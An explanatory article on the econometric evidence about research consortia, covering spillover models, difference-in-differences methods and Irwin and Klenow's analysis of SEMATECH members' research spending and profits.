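# Do research consortia improve their members' innovation? The econometric evidence

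## What research consortia are and how their effects are measured

A research consortium is an organisation in which several firms jointly fund or carry out research and share the results. Economists often call it a "research joint venture". The firms are often rivals, and governments often contribute money. The best-known American example is SEMATECH, which 14 semiconductor makers formed in 1987, with the Department of Defense paying about half its budget. Japanese ministries sponsored well over a hundred consortia between 1980 and 1992, and European governments have run similar programmes.

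Theorists have written much since the 1980s about when joint research should help the firms that take part, but far fewer researchers have tested whether it does. In *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003), Flamm and Wang found only three studies of the SEMATECH consortium with any claim to rigour.

### What counts as a consortium

The most precise definitions of research consortia come from antitrust law, because lawmakers who forbid many agreements between competitors must specify which ones they allow. The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* covers ventures in which two or more parties act together for purposes including theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. The definition excludes exchanging prices or sales figures beyond what the venture needs, dividing up markets and, with a narrow exception for protecting the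 venture's secrets, restricting members' other research. Members therefore keep their own laboratories, and much of the evidence concerns whether they expand or shrink them once the joint work begins.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) defines research as joint if a joint team does it, the parties together hand it to an outsider, or they divide the tasks among themselves. To qualify for the European Commission's exemption from competition law, the parties must agree that all of them get full access to the final results as soon as those exist. One party may have to compensate another for access, but the price cannot be so high that it effectively prevents access.

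The Federal Trade Commission and the U.S. Department of Justice observed in their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) that most mergers permanently end competition between the parties in the relevant markets, while most collaborations preserve some competition and eventually end. The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 and, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), opened a public inquiry into new ones in February 2026. The economic difference between mergers and collaborations does not depend on the outcome of that inquiry.

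A licence sells the right to use existing knowledge, whereas consortium members pay for research before anyone knows whether it will work. A standards body gets firms to agree on a common specification, which may require no new research. Congress defines such bodies separately, by their open procedures, balance of interests and right of appeal. An ordinary research subsidy is public money for a firm's own project, with no duty to share anything with rivals. Many consortia also receive subsidies, however, so any success their members have may be due entirely to the money rather than to the joint organisation.

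### Replacing research or adding to it

A spillover is knowledge from one firm's research that benefits another firm that did not pay for it. It can spread through departing employees, for example, or when a competitor takes a product apart. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) estimates from data on U.S. firms that the returns to society from research are at least twice those to the firm that does it. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extends the data to 2015 and puts the ratio at about four, up from three. A firm that considers only its own costs and gains will therefore pass over a lot of research that would be worth doing for society.

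Firms can also waste money by doing the same work separately, which economists call duplicated research. An invented example of two chip makers, A and B, can illustrate both problems. Each firm spends $10 million a year on research: $6 million on its own designs and $4 million on testing a new machine that both want to use. The tests are the same, so neither firm learns anything new from the second $4 million.

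The two firms could also study contamination in factories, but neither is doing so. The study would cost $4 million and, because the results would leak, add $3 million to each firm's profits. A firm that paid for it alone would lose $1 million while the other gained $3 million without paying, so both wait. Yet the study is worth $6 million to the two firms together, and if they split the cost equally, each would come out $1 million ahead.

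To keep track of what a consortium does here, it helps to count each firm's effective research, meaning all the research it can use: its own plus the useful part of what others share with it. Valuing research at what it cost to do, and assuming for now that both firms can use all of the joint results:

| Arrangement | Each firm's spending ($ million) | Each firm's effective research ($ million) |
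|---|---|---|
| No consortium | 10 | 10 |
| Joint machine test only | 8 | 10 |
| Joint contamination study only | 12 | 14 |
| Both | 10 | 14 |

The joint test saves the firms money without changing what they know, while the joint study increases both their spending and their knowledge. If they do both, their spending does not change, so an economist who looked only at their accounts would conclude that the consortium had no effect.

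A firm's savings also depend on how much of the joint research is useful to it. Suppose firm A's factory is unusual and only half of the joint machine test applies to it. A then gets $2 million of useful research for its $2 million contribution, has to spend another $2 million to fill the gap, and saves nothing. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) include this in their account of SEMATECH by giving each member its own usefulness factor, and suggest that the firms that quit may be those with a low factor.

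The main dispute about consortia is which row of the table real ones resemble. Joint research may replace work that members would have done anyway, or it may add work that nobody would have done. Irwin and Klenow call the first view the sharing hypothesis, under which a consortium ends duplication and so gives members the same knowledge for less money. They call the second the commitment hypothesis, under which a consortium binds members to pay for widely useful research that each would otherwise leave to others. Both hypotheses can hold at once, as in the last row.

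Whether consortia improve their members' innovation bears on whether governments should subsidise them. Irwin and Klenow argue that firms have enough private incentive to stop duplicating each other's work, so sharing alone does not justify a subsidy. Flamm and Wang consider this conclusion hasty, since research can be worth more to society than to the firm doing it even when nothing leaks to competitors. Some of the apparent benefits may also not come from consortia, if the firms that join would have done well anyway.

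### What researchers can observe

Economists use research spending, patents, productivity and profit as proxies for effective research, which nobody observes directly. Each proxy can mislead in a different way.

Research spending is a convenient measure because listed firms report it every year. Economists usually divide it by sales, to compare large firms with small ones, and call the result research intensity. But spending is an input to research, so a fall in it can mean less effort or less waste. Flamm and Wang point out that under pure information sharing, a drop in members' research intensity would be good news, since costs and prices would fall while members knew as much as before or more. The ratio also changes when sales change. A firm that loses a big customer becomes more research-intensive even if its research spending stays the same, and a young firm looks research-intensive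 because the products it is paying to develop have yet to sell. Consortium money can also be hard to trace. Branstetter and Sakakibara, in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), knew the total budget of each Japanese consortium they studied but had only imperfect information on how the subsidies and contributions were split between firms and years.

Patents are a more direct measure of results. Branstetter and Sakakibara examined a theory in which research lowers production costs, but they judged that effect practically impossible to measure. Research takes a long and variable time to affect production, and the firms were large and made many products, only a few of which were touched by any one consortium. So they counted patent applications in the technologies each consortium targeted, assuming that firms patent some fraction of their useful inventions.

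Matt Clancy, reviewing the research in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, concludes that inventors patent fewer than half of their inventions. Most studies that start from entrants or winners in innovation prizes find a matching patent for only 10 to 30% of them, though one Japanese study found patents behind nearly all the winners. The share also varies widely between sectors. Patent counts can mislead if joining a consortium changes this share. A constant share, even a low one, would do little harm, because a firm with twice the inventions would still have twice the patents. But members might patent more of their inventions to establish ownership before sharing a laboratory with competitors, which would raise patent counts without any increase in invention. The share can also fall. Many of the Japanese consortia had to own the patents that came directly out of their research,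 which gave members a reason to hold back a discovery until the project had ended.

Patents also differ greatly in value. Branstetter and Sakakibara partly address this by separately counting the patents that Japanese firms obtained in the United States, since a firm will seldom translate and rework an application for an idea it thinks little of. Patent offices can also distort the figures. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, traced the fall in U.S. patent grants during the 1970s to tight budgets at the Patent Office. He still concluded that patent data are a unique resource for studying technical change, and economists have continued to use them, partly because they have nothing better.

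Productivity, the amount a firm produces with given inputs, is even closer to what governments hope to improve. Irwin and Klenow measured its growth as growth in sales, adjusted for price changes, minus growth in the number of employees. In their sample of semiconductor firms, productivity grew by about 9% a year on average, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so swings of that size around the average were common. Raising members' productivity growth by two or three points would be a very good result for a consortium, but the effect would be too small to distinguish from this variation.

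Profit has the same problem, since exchange rates, trade agreements and shifts in demand all affect it. It is also ambiguous in a way that productivity is not. A member's profit may rise simply because the firm has cut its research budget. Profits may also stay flat when the research succeeds, because if all the members lower their costs and compete hard, prices fall and their customers get the benefit.

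### Separating cause from coincidence

Even with a perfect measure, researchers would still have to estimate what members would have done without the consortium. Firms choose whether to join, and organisers choose whom to invite, so members may already differ from non-members. This problem is called selection. Branstetter and Sakakibara call it probably the greatest statistical difficulty in measuring the effect of government support on commercial research, because the firms that take part tend to have strong research already.

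The usual first step is a comparison called difference-in-differences. Suppose that members and non-members of an invented consortium took out these numbers of patents per firm per year:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 52 |
| Non-members | 20 | 27 |

After the consortium formed, members averaged 25 more patents per firm per year than non-members, but they had already led by 20 before it existed. Members' average rose by 12, while non-members' rose by 7 over the same years. Difference-in-differences subtracts the non-members' gain from the members' gain, which leaves 12 − 7 = 5 patents per firm per year.

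The estimate of 5 is correct only if members would also have gained 7 patents without the consortium. They might have gained more if they joined just as they were about to expand. Spillovers can also make the estimate wrong. If 3 of the non-members' 7 extra patents came from knowledge that leaked out of the consortium, both groups would have gained only 4 without it, so the consortium gave its members 8. For this reason, Irwin and Klenow stress that their method measures SEMATECH's effect on members only relative to non-members.

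The same four numbers can also suggest that the consortium hurt its members, because their patents grew by 30% while non-members' grew by 35%. The consortium appears to help if we assume that members would otherwise have gained the same number of patents as non-members, but to hurt if we assume that their patents would have grown by the same percentage. We can't tell from these numbers alone which assumption is right.

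Real studies cover many firms over many years, so economists use regressions, which are equations fitted to the data to separate the influence of several factors. Fixed effects are terms in a regression that absorb everything constant about a firm, a year or a consortium. With a firm fixed effect, the economist compares Intel in one year with Intel in another, which removes the influence of Intel's permanent advantages. A year fixed effect removes a boom or slump that hits the whole industry. Firm effects also correct for turnover in the sample. If research-heavy start-ups replace older firms among the non-members, the non-members' average rises even though no single firm has changed. Fixed effects cannot remove the influence of anything that changes at about the time a firm joins, such as the arrival of a new chief executive who believes in research. A regression with a term for each consortium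 also cannot measure the effect of a feature that all the members of a consortium share, because the term absorbs it.

An instrumental variable can help account for the changes that fixed effects miss. It influences whether a firm joins a consortium but affects the firm's results in no other way. A lottery for places would be ideal, because the draw would be unrelated to a firm's prospects. Such lotteries are rare, so economists look for substitutes. To isolate the effect of research spending, for instance, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper or more expensive for reasons outside the firm.

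Good instruments for consortium membership are scarce. Irwin and Klenow tried firm size, reasoning that larger firms have more to gain from joint research. They found that size was uncorrelated with research intensity before SEMATECH began, which was some evidence that it did not affect the results other than through membership. But an instrument must also strongly predict membership, and size predicted it poorly.

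Every estimate from these methods has a standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically differ from the true effect by chance. If the gain of 5 patents had a standard error of 2, the plausible range would be about 1 to 9, and economists would call the result statistically significant because the range excludes zero. With a standard error of 4, the range would be about −3 to 13, so the study could not rule out that the consortium reduced its members' patents, had no effect or increased them substantially.

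## Why joint research can raise or lower members' spending

Economists on every side of the dispute over consortia use a few related models, the best known dating from 1986 to 1992. In these models, rival firms decide how much research to do and then compete to sell their products. The models differ in what the firms can agree on beforehand. Members may spend several times what they would have spent alone, or less than half, depending on the agreement and on how much knowledge would have leaked without it.

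### A model with two firms

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, started from a common expectation. Firms that cooperate on research should spend less, because they stop duplicating work, and should produce less, because they have more monopoly power. Their model shows that both spending and output can rise instead.

Two firms make the same product. If they offer Q units between them, the price is a − bQ. Before any research, each unit costs A to make. Firm 1's research lowers its own unit cost by x₁, and a fraction β of firm 2's cost reduction, x₂, leaks to firm 1 for free:

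firm 1's unit cost = A − x₁ − βx₂

The spillover β ranges from 0, where a firm gains nothing from its rival's research, to 1, where it gains as much from its rival's research as from its own. A cost reduction of x requires research spending of γx²/2, so doubling the reduction quadruples the spending.

After the research, each firm chooses its output, taking the other's as given. Firm 1 then produces

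q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

and earns bq₁² before paying for its research, so anything that raises its output also raises its profit.

The last term, (2β − 1)x₂, is the effect of firm 2's research on firm 1. In this kind of market, a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own costs as to its rival's. Each unit of x₂ lowers firm 1's costs by β through the leak, which contributes 2β. It also lowers firm 2's own costs by one unit, which makes firm 2 a tougher competitor and contributes −1. Each firm's research therefore hurts the other if β is below one half and helps it if β is above one half.

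A firm that chooses its research alone ignores this effect and considers only the 2 − β in front of x₁. Firms that choose together to maximise their combined profit count both effects, and (2 − β) + (2β − 1) = 1 + β. The solutions are:

chosen separately: x = (2 − β)(a − A) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

chosen jointly: x = (1 + β)(a − A) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The only difference is that 1 + β replaces 2 − β, and 1 + β is larger exactly when β is more than one half.

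Suppose that a − A is $10, b is 1, γ is 4 and output is in millions of units:

| Leakage | Research chosen | Cost reduction from own research ($ per unit) | Each firm's research spending ($ million) | Total output (million units) | Each firm's profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | Separately | 1.14 | 2.58 | 7.58 | 11.77 |
| β = 0.2 | Jointly | 0.72 | 1.05 | 7.25 | 12.08 |
| β = 0.8 | Separately | 0.76 | 1.15 | 7.58 | 13.20 |
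| β = 0.8 | Jointly | 1.22 | 2.97 | 8.13 | 13.55 |

With high leakage, joint choice more than doubles research spending and lowers the price by 55 cents. As the commitment hypothesis predicts, each firm now pays for research whose benefits it would otherwise have given away. With low leakage, joint choice cuts spending by about 60% and raises the price customers pay by 33 cents. The firms spend less because they have agreed to compete less in research. They aren't eliminating duplicated work, because in this model one firm's discoveries always add to the other's.

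Profits rise by a little under 3% in both cases, so firms' desire to cooperate is not evidence that they will do more research. In *On the Prisoner's Dilemma in R&D with Input Spillovers*, Burr, Knauff and Stepanova (2013) find in a related model that firms gain most from setting research spending jointly when no research leaks between them. If they set it separately in that case, each firm does research mainly to keep up with the other, and both would be better off if neither did any.

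d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also worked out how much research would be best for society if firms produced the efficient amount. With the numbers above, the answer is a cost reduction of $1.83 when β is 0.2 and $3.78 when β is 0.8. Joint choice at high leakage is therefore an improvement but still provides less than a third of the ideal. If the firms also set their output jointly, they would do slightly more research at high leakage ($1.41) but sell only 6.27 million units. That is a reason for competition law to allow joint research while forbidding joint pricing.

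### Sharing results and sharing budgets

So far the firms have agreed only on how much research each will do, and β has stayed the same. A consortium can also change β. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers: Erratum* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1990) notes that knowledge spreads more easily between members of an agreement than between outsiders, and that β reaches 1 if members communicate perfectly, for example in a common laboratory. Leakage also depends on the type of work, and is probably higher for general research than for developing a particular product.

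Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) distinguished agreements to set research budgets jointly from agreements to share all results. Firms can make either agreement, both or neither. Flamm and Wang call joint budgeting "coordination" and distinguish it from information sharing.

Kamien, Muller and Zang also changed how spillovers enter the model. They define a firm's effective research as its own spending plus β times its rival's, and its cost reduction as the square root of effective research divided by γ. In the 1988 model, a firm instead adds the cost reductions that leak from its rival to its own. If everything leaks, two laboratories that each achieve half of a cost reduction spend half as much in total as one laboratory that achieves all of it, just by splitting the work. Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, argues that this makes the 1988 model questionable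 when spillovers are large, so its results for β = 0.8 may be too favourable to joint research.

Burr and colleagues give formulas for the cost reduction that each firm ends up with, where c is the unit cost before research:

budgets set separately: (2 − β)(a − c) / [9bγ − (2 − β)]

budgets set jointly: (1 + β)(a − c) / [9bγ − (1 + β)]

The threshold is again one half. Firms that share all their results have a β of 1. The table below uses the same demand and margin as before. This model has no ½ in its formula for the cost of research, so setting γ = 2 keeps that cost the same as in the earlier example.

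| Arrangement | Each firm's spending ($ million) | Each firm's effective research ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, β = 0.2 | 2.06 | 2.47 |
| Joint budgets, β = 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| Separate budgets, β = 0.8 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Joint budgets, β = 0.8 | 1.37 | 2.47 |
| Full sharing, voluntary contributions | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Full sharing, joint budgets | 1.56 | 3.13 |

Full sharing with joint budgets produces the most effective research. In *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, Kamien and Zang (1993) add that it leads to lower prices and higher profits than sharing alone, joint budgeting alone or no cooperation.

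The effect of this arrangement on spending depends on how much research leaked between firms beforehand. If β was 0.2, each firm's spending falls by about a quarter, from $2.06 million to $1.56 million, even though its effective research rises. If β was 0.8, spending nearly triples. With these numbers, spending falls if β was below about one third and rises if it was above. The same successful consortium could therefore reduce spending in one industry and raise it in another. A cut in spending could also come from the truce in the table's second row, where effective research falls by more than half.

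Effective research is lowest of all when members share all results and contribute voluntarily, because each member can free-ride on research that others paid for. A dollar of research lowers a firm's costs and its rival's costs equally, whichever of them spends it, so each firm contributes little. Flamm and Wang observe that, taken literally, the theory implies that SEMATECH raised the industry's effective research if members jointly chose and funded the projects, but lowered it if each member decided how much to give.

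Michael Katz had similarly concluded in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (1986) that agreements in which firms let each other use their patents for free reduce innovation, even though sharing makes research more efficient. The remedy in his model is to share costs as well as results. Suppose ten members share all their results, and a project costs $1 million and brings each member $200,000. A member that paid the whole bill would lose money, but the project is worth doing if each member pays $100,000. In Katz's model, research tends to rise when members share costs without sharing more results, and to fall when they share more results without sharing costs.

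Firms could also license discoveries to each other afterwards instead of forming a consortium. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, warn that comparing a consortium with complete isolation overstates the consortium's benefits. But licensing can fail and lead to duplication. Suppose an invention would cost $6 million to develop and be worth $10 million to each of two firms. If one firm waits for the other to develop it, the inventor can charge nearly $10 million for a licence. Each firm therefore develops the invention itself, and together they spend $12 million on something they could have had for $6 million. An agreement made in advance solves the problem because neither firm yet has an invention that the other needs. Firms can also check a partner's financial contribution more easily than they can judge the value of a discovery they have not seen.

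### Rivalry between members

In all these examples, the two firms sell the same product. Katz's model lets the degree of competition vary. He concludes that industry-wide agreements tend to benefit society when product competition is weak, when knowledge would leak without an agreement, when members can share a lot of knowledge, and when they work on basic research rather than development.

Rivalry matters because a firm gains less from lower costs if its competitors' costs fall too. Katz and Ordover give the extreme case of firms that sell identical products, have the same costs and compete on price. If a shared discovery lowers everyone's unit cost from $20 to $18, competition lowers the price from $20 to $18 as well. Customers get the whole benefit, so the firms have no reason to pay for the research. If the same firms sold in unrelated markets, each could keep part of the saving as profit.

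Katz and Ordover distinguish technological spillovers, which are leaks of knowledge, from competitive spillovers, which are the effects of one firm's research on another's sales. When members' products compete, the competitive spillover is negative, and members who set their research levels jointly do less research than they would separately, unless enough knowledge leaks to outweigh this effect. When the products complement each other, as chips and computers do, a better chip helps the computer maker, so setting research levels jointly can increase research even if no knowledge leaks.

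Branstetter and Sakakibara drew two predictions from Katz's model and later tested them on Japanese consortia. They predicted that a consortium would get better results when there was more potential for spillovers within it, and worse results when its members competed more with each other.

The two influences may be hard to separate because members help decide how much knowledge spreads. Majewski, an economist at the U.S. Department of Justice, examined the contracts behind research collaborations and found that direct competitors are more likely to outsource the joint work. She suggests that many consortia organise themselves to avoid spillovers. A consortium of close rivals might therefore disappoint both because its members compete away their gains and because they have arranged to learn little from each other.

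### Absorptive capacity

The models above assume that a firm spends nothing to use the research that reaches it. In 1989 Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm must do its own research to understand and apply the research of others, an ability they called absorptive capacity. A chip maker without process engineers, for instance, would get little from a report on a new etching technique.

*Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy* (Leahy and Neary, 2007) added to the theory of joint research the idea that a firm must do its own research to learn from others'. Leahy and Neary find that this makes a firm's own research more valuable, since it also helps the firm use what others discover. It also reduces the effective spillover, which is the benefit of one more unit of a rival's research relative to one more unit of the firm's own.

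One formula that they discuss, from Kamien and Zang, puts numbers on this:

usable rival research = (1 − δ) × (own research)^δ × (rival's research)^(1 − δ)

δ measures how difficult it is to absorb research. Suppose δ is 0.2 and the two firms do equal amounts of research, so each can use 80% of the other's. If the rival does one more unit, usable research rises by only 0.64, because the firm's own research has not increased too. With β at 0.8, that is worth 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51 units of the firm's own research. One more unit of its own research is worth 1 directly, plus 0.13 because the firm can absorb more from its rival. The effective spillover is the ratio of these two values, 0.51 / 1.13, or about 0.45.

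In the two-firm model, joint choice raises research only if this effective spillover exceeds one half. When β = 0.8, a modest difficulty in absorbing research is therefore enough to make joint choice lower research instead. With this formula, once δ exceeds about 0.23, even a β of 1 is too low for joint choice to raise research. In *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, Grünfeld also finds that absorptive capacity raises the level of spillovers at which joint research starts to increase spending. Leahy and Neary show that if absorption is difficult enough, society can be better off with separate research than with a consortium whose members share everything.

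Absorptive capacity also limits free-riding. A member that closed its own laboratory to rely on the consortium's results might soon be unable to use them. Members may therefore keep spending on work that looks like duplication but partly helps them learn from each other.

### What the models leave out

Most of the models put every firm in the industry into the consortium, whereas SEMATECH and the Japanese consortia had members and non-members. Katz let firms choose whether to join, which creates another chance to free-ride. If a lot of knowledge leaks out of the consortium, a firm may do better by staying outside and using it for free. Katz and Ordover note that an agreement to slow research down has the same weakness, since outsiders also benefit when their rivals do less research. They doubt the popular belief that only antitrust law kept American firms from cooperating, and point to the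 collapse of U.S. Memories, a proposed chip-making venture. Non-members may also change their own research in response to the consortium, which is another reason comparing them with members can mislead.

The standard models also leave out subsidies. Flamm and Wang point out that if a government matches members' contributions, a firm may receive more than a dollar of effective research for each dollar that a rival puts in, which would make β greater than 1, outside the range the models consider. Von Graevenitz (2002), in *The complementarity of RJVs and R&D subsidies when absorptive capacity matters*, includes subsidies and finds that promoting joint ventures and subsidising research work better together, and that either policy alone may do harm. If that is right, one cannot neatly separate the effects of money and cooperation on a subsidised consortium's success.

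In practice, consortium members also cooperate on some projects while competing on others. SEMATECH's members paid for common projects and kept their other research as secret as they could, so β was high for the common projects and low for the rest. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do both kinds of research, and finds that each kind reinforces the other. With two firms, cooperative research makes up between 20% and 80% of all research, and its share rises with spillovers.

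Flamm and Wang describe a simple way that sharing research can lead firms to do more work of their own. Suppose two firms each have an idea for a product that would earn $20 million. Each must first spend $12 million on the same preliminary research and then $10 million on its own design. Alone, each would lose $2 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary research, each spends $6 million on it plus $10 million on its design, and earns a $4 million profit. Each firm's research spending rises from nothing to $16 million, even though no knowledge leaks and the firms cooperate only to avoid paying for the same work twice.

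## The case that consortia save duplicated research: SEMATECH

The best-known evidence that a consortium can end duplicated research comes from SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow found that its members cut their research spending relative to other American chip makers, and concluded that the firms had each been paying for much of the same work. The strength of that conclusion depends partly on how SEMATECH spent its members' money.

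### How SEMATECH worked

American chip makers formed SEMATECH in August 1987 because they were losing ground to Japanese ones. A Defense Department task force had found Japanese companies ahead in 12 of 25 semiconductor products and processes and American companies ahead in 5, according to *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The 14 members included Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and Motorola. They wanted to shrink the lines etched on a chip from 0.8 microns, or thousandths of a millimetre, to 0.5 and then 0.35. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips, and its members stayed free to do any research on their own.

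The consortium's budget was about $200 million a year, half from members and half from the Defense Department. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with $50 million in sales therefore paid 2%, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. Members promised full funding for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. A firm that joined late owed dues for every year since the founding. According to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), the founders adopted this rule to discourage companies from waiting to see whether the consortium would succeed.

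Members also lent staff. In 1991, 219 of SEMATECH's 716 workers were employees of member companies. They typically spent two years at its site in Austin, Texas, and then took what they had learned back to their companies. GAO interviewed executives from seven members for *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991), and five called this personal contact the most effective way to get technology out of the consortium.

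At first, members also had temporary exclusive use of the results. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and SEMATECH licensed its knowledge only to members for two years. In 1991 SEMATECH dropped the restriction on equipment because its suppliers needed to sell worldwide to survive. Members kept the right to order new machines first, which Irwin and Klenow estimate could put them six to nine months ahead.

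SEMATECH's research changed too. It originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in its own facility, testing machines and manufacturing methods. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) recounts that an internal study then found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. In 1989 SEMATECH made rescuing those suppliers a priority, and by 1991 it was spending about 48% of its budget on outside research, mostly under contracts with the suppliers. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, all complaining about the new direction.

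This shift matters for the dispute over duplication because SEMATECH saves its members money when it tests a machine that each would otherwise have tested. A grant to an equipment maker is more like paying for widely useful research that no single chip maker would have funded. Irwin and Klenow point out this difference, but their estimates treat 1988 to 1993 as a single period and so mix the two kinds of work.

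### What each hypothesis predicts

Irwin and Klenow describe a member's effective research with one equation:

effective research = own research + (1 + λ) × θ × all members' contributions

Here λ is the amount the government adds to each dollar from members, which was $1. The usefulness factor θ is the value to a member of one dollar of consortium research, measured in dollars of the member's own research. If θ is 0.1, a member would value $10 million of SEMATECH's work as much as $1 million of its own.

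Suppose the 14 members are the same size and each contributes 1% of its sales. Their contributions total 14% of one member's sales, and the government's match doubles this to 28%. Each member therefore receives useful research worth 28θ% of its sales.

Under the sharing hypothesis, this research replaces work the member was already doing. The member still runs a large laboratory, so SEMATECH does not change the marginal cost or return of its research, and the member wants the same amount of effective research as before. It cuts its own research by 28θ% of sales but pays 1% in dues, so its total spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales. The member breaks even when θ is 1/28, or about 0.036. If θ reached 0.36, SEMATECH would replace all the research in the member's own laboratory, which did not happen.

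Under the commitment hypothesis, SEMATECH pays for research that nobody was doing, so members have no duplicate research to cut. Their total spending rises by their dues, which are at most 1% of sales, or about $100 million a year combined. If SEMATECH did both kinds of work, the change in spending could be anywhere between these two predictions.

The hypotheses also imply different paths for profits and productivity:

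| | Sharing | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Members' total research spending | Falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales | Rises by up to 1% of sales |
| Members' profits | Rise at once, by the amount saved on research | Fall at first, then rise from 1989 or 1990 |
| Members' productivity growth | Does not change | Speeds up after a delay |

Each hypothesis also has to explain why only some firms joined. If the purpose was to fund widely useful research, a firm would prefer to let others pay, so the consortium needed the subsidy and the exclusivity rules to attract members. If the purpose was to end duplication, the consortium needed minimum dues, because otherwise each member would have contributed almost nothing and relied on the others. θ must also have varied between firms, because if it had been the same for all of them, all but the smallest chip makers would have wanted to join.

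### Members compared with non-members

Irwin and Klenow used the published accounts of U.S. firms whose main business was semiconductors. Their sample has 689 annual observations of 71 firms between 1970 and 1993. It includes only six of SEMATECH's 14 members: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. Large members such as IBM and AT&T are missing because chips were only part of their business.

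Before 1988, members spent an average of 10.5% of sales on research and non-members 7.4%. From 1988 on, members averaged 11.4% and non-members 11.3%. The share rose by 0.9 percentage points for members and 3.9 for non-members, so the simple difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of membership is −3.0 points. Some of this difference may come from new, research-heavy firms entering the industry.

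The regression therefore includes firm and year fixed effects and a firm's age group. It also includes the firm's research intensity in the previous year, because a company cannot expand or close laboratories quickly without great expense. Irwin and Klenow estimated it for two periods, first counting every firm-year equally and then giving more weight to firms with more assets:

| Period | Weighting | Effect of membership (percentage points of sales) | Standard error |
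|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1993 | Equal | −1.30 | 0.49 |
| 1970–1993 | By assets | −1.02 | 0.33 |
| 1980–1993 | Equal | −1.83 | 0.60 |
| 1980–1993 | By assets | −1.84 | 0.49 |

All four estimates are statistically significant. When Irwin and Klenow divided research by assets instead of sales, they found a fall of 1.0 to 1.5 points. They got similar results when they moved SEMATECH's starting date by a year in either direction and when they left out Intel.

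To convert these percentages into dollars, they took a fall of 1.4 percentage points as typical. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991 and spent $2.2 billion, or 10.6%, on research. Without SEMATECH, the members would have spent 12%, or $2.5 billion. The difference is $300 million a year, about 9% of what all the firms in the sample would have spent on research. This assumes that SEMATECH did not affect anyone's sales or non-members' research.

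The regression implies a larger cut in the long run, because a firm's research intensity depends partly on its intensity the year before, so a cut in one year carries over into the next. The eventual effect is about 1.3 to 2.3 times the first year's, depending on the version of the regression.

SEMATECH had no control over its members' other research, so an agreement to compete less in research is an unlikely alternative explanation for the fall in their spending. Firms in the models sometimes make such agreements when they have joint budgets.

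The comparison with non-members is a more serious weakness. If non-members responded to SEMATECH by raising their research by one point of sales, the regression would show a one-point cut by members even if members had changed nothing. Irwin and Klenow also acknowledge that firms did not join at random. If some members already planned to slow the growth of their research, for example, firm fixed effects would not remove the influence of those plans. The sample includes only six members, with 32 firm-years from them after SEMATECH began, so such plans at two or three companies could have shifted the average considerably. Flamm and Wang later re-analysed the data with more firms and years.

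### The value of a consortium dollar

If the sharing hypothesis is right, the fall in spending reveals how useful SEMATECH's research was. A fall of 1.4 points means that 28θ − 1 = 1.4, so θ = 2.4/28, or about 0.086. For an invented member with $1 billion in sales and a research budget of 10% of sales, this gives:

| | Without SEMATECH ($ million) | With SEMATECH ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Own research | 100 | 76 |
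| Dues | 0 | 10 |
| Total spending | 100 | 86 |
| Useful research from SEMATECH | 0 | 24 |
| Effective research | 100 | 100 |

Each dollar that SEMATECH spends replaces less than 9 cents of research at any one member, so no firm would pay for the work alone. But all 14 members can use the same results, so the dollar is worth 14 × $0.086, or about $1.20, to them together. Because the government matches members' dues, each dollar of dues pays for $2 of research, which is worth about 17 cents to each member and $2.40 to the group.

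If members saved $300 million a year, the true θ must have been higher. The formula assumes that every member paid 1% of its sales, which would have come to $207 million in 1991 for the six members in the sample, about twice what all 14 members actually contributed. With dues capped at $15 million each, the six paid at most $90 million. To save $300 million after dues, they would have had to cut their own research by $306 million to $390 million, an average of $51 million to $65 million each. SEMATECH's total budget was about $200 million, so each dollar it spent would have replaced 25 to 33 cents of research at each of the six.

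The $300 million would imply a lot of overlap in members' research. According to GAO, SEMATECH spent $349 million of its first $990 million on building and running its facilities, and another $371 million on outside research. Most chip makers would not have built such a facility or paid for all those suppliers' projects themselves. The members may have been duplicating an unusually large amount of work, but it is at least as likely that some of the $300 million has nothing to do with SEMATECH.

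### Profits, investment and productivity

Irwin and Klenow also used the same kind of regression to compare members' profits with non-members'. Membership raised profits as a share of sales by 5 to 7 percentage points, and as a share of assets by 2 to 5 points. They consider this broadly consistent with the sharing hypothesis, under which savings on research become profit.

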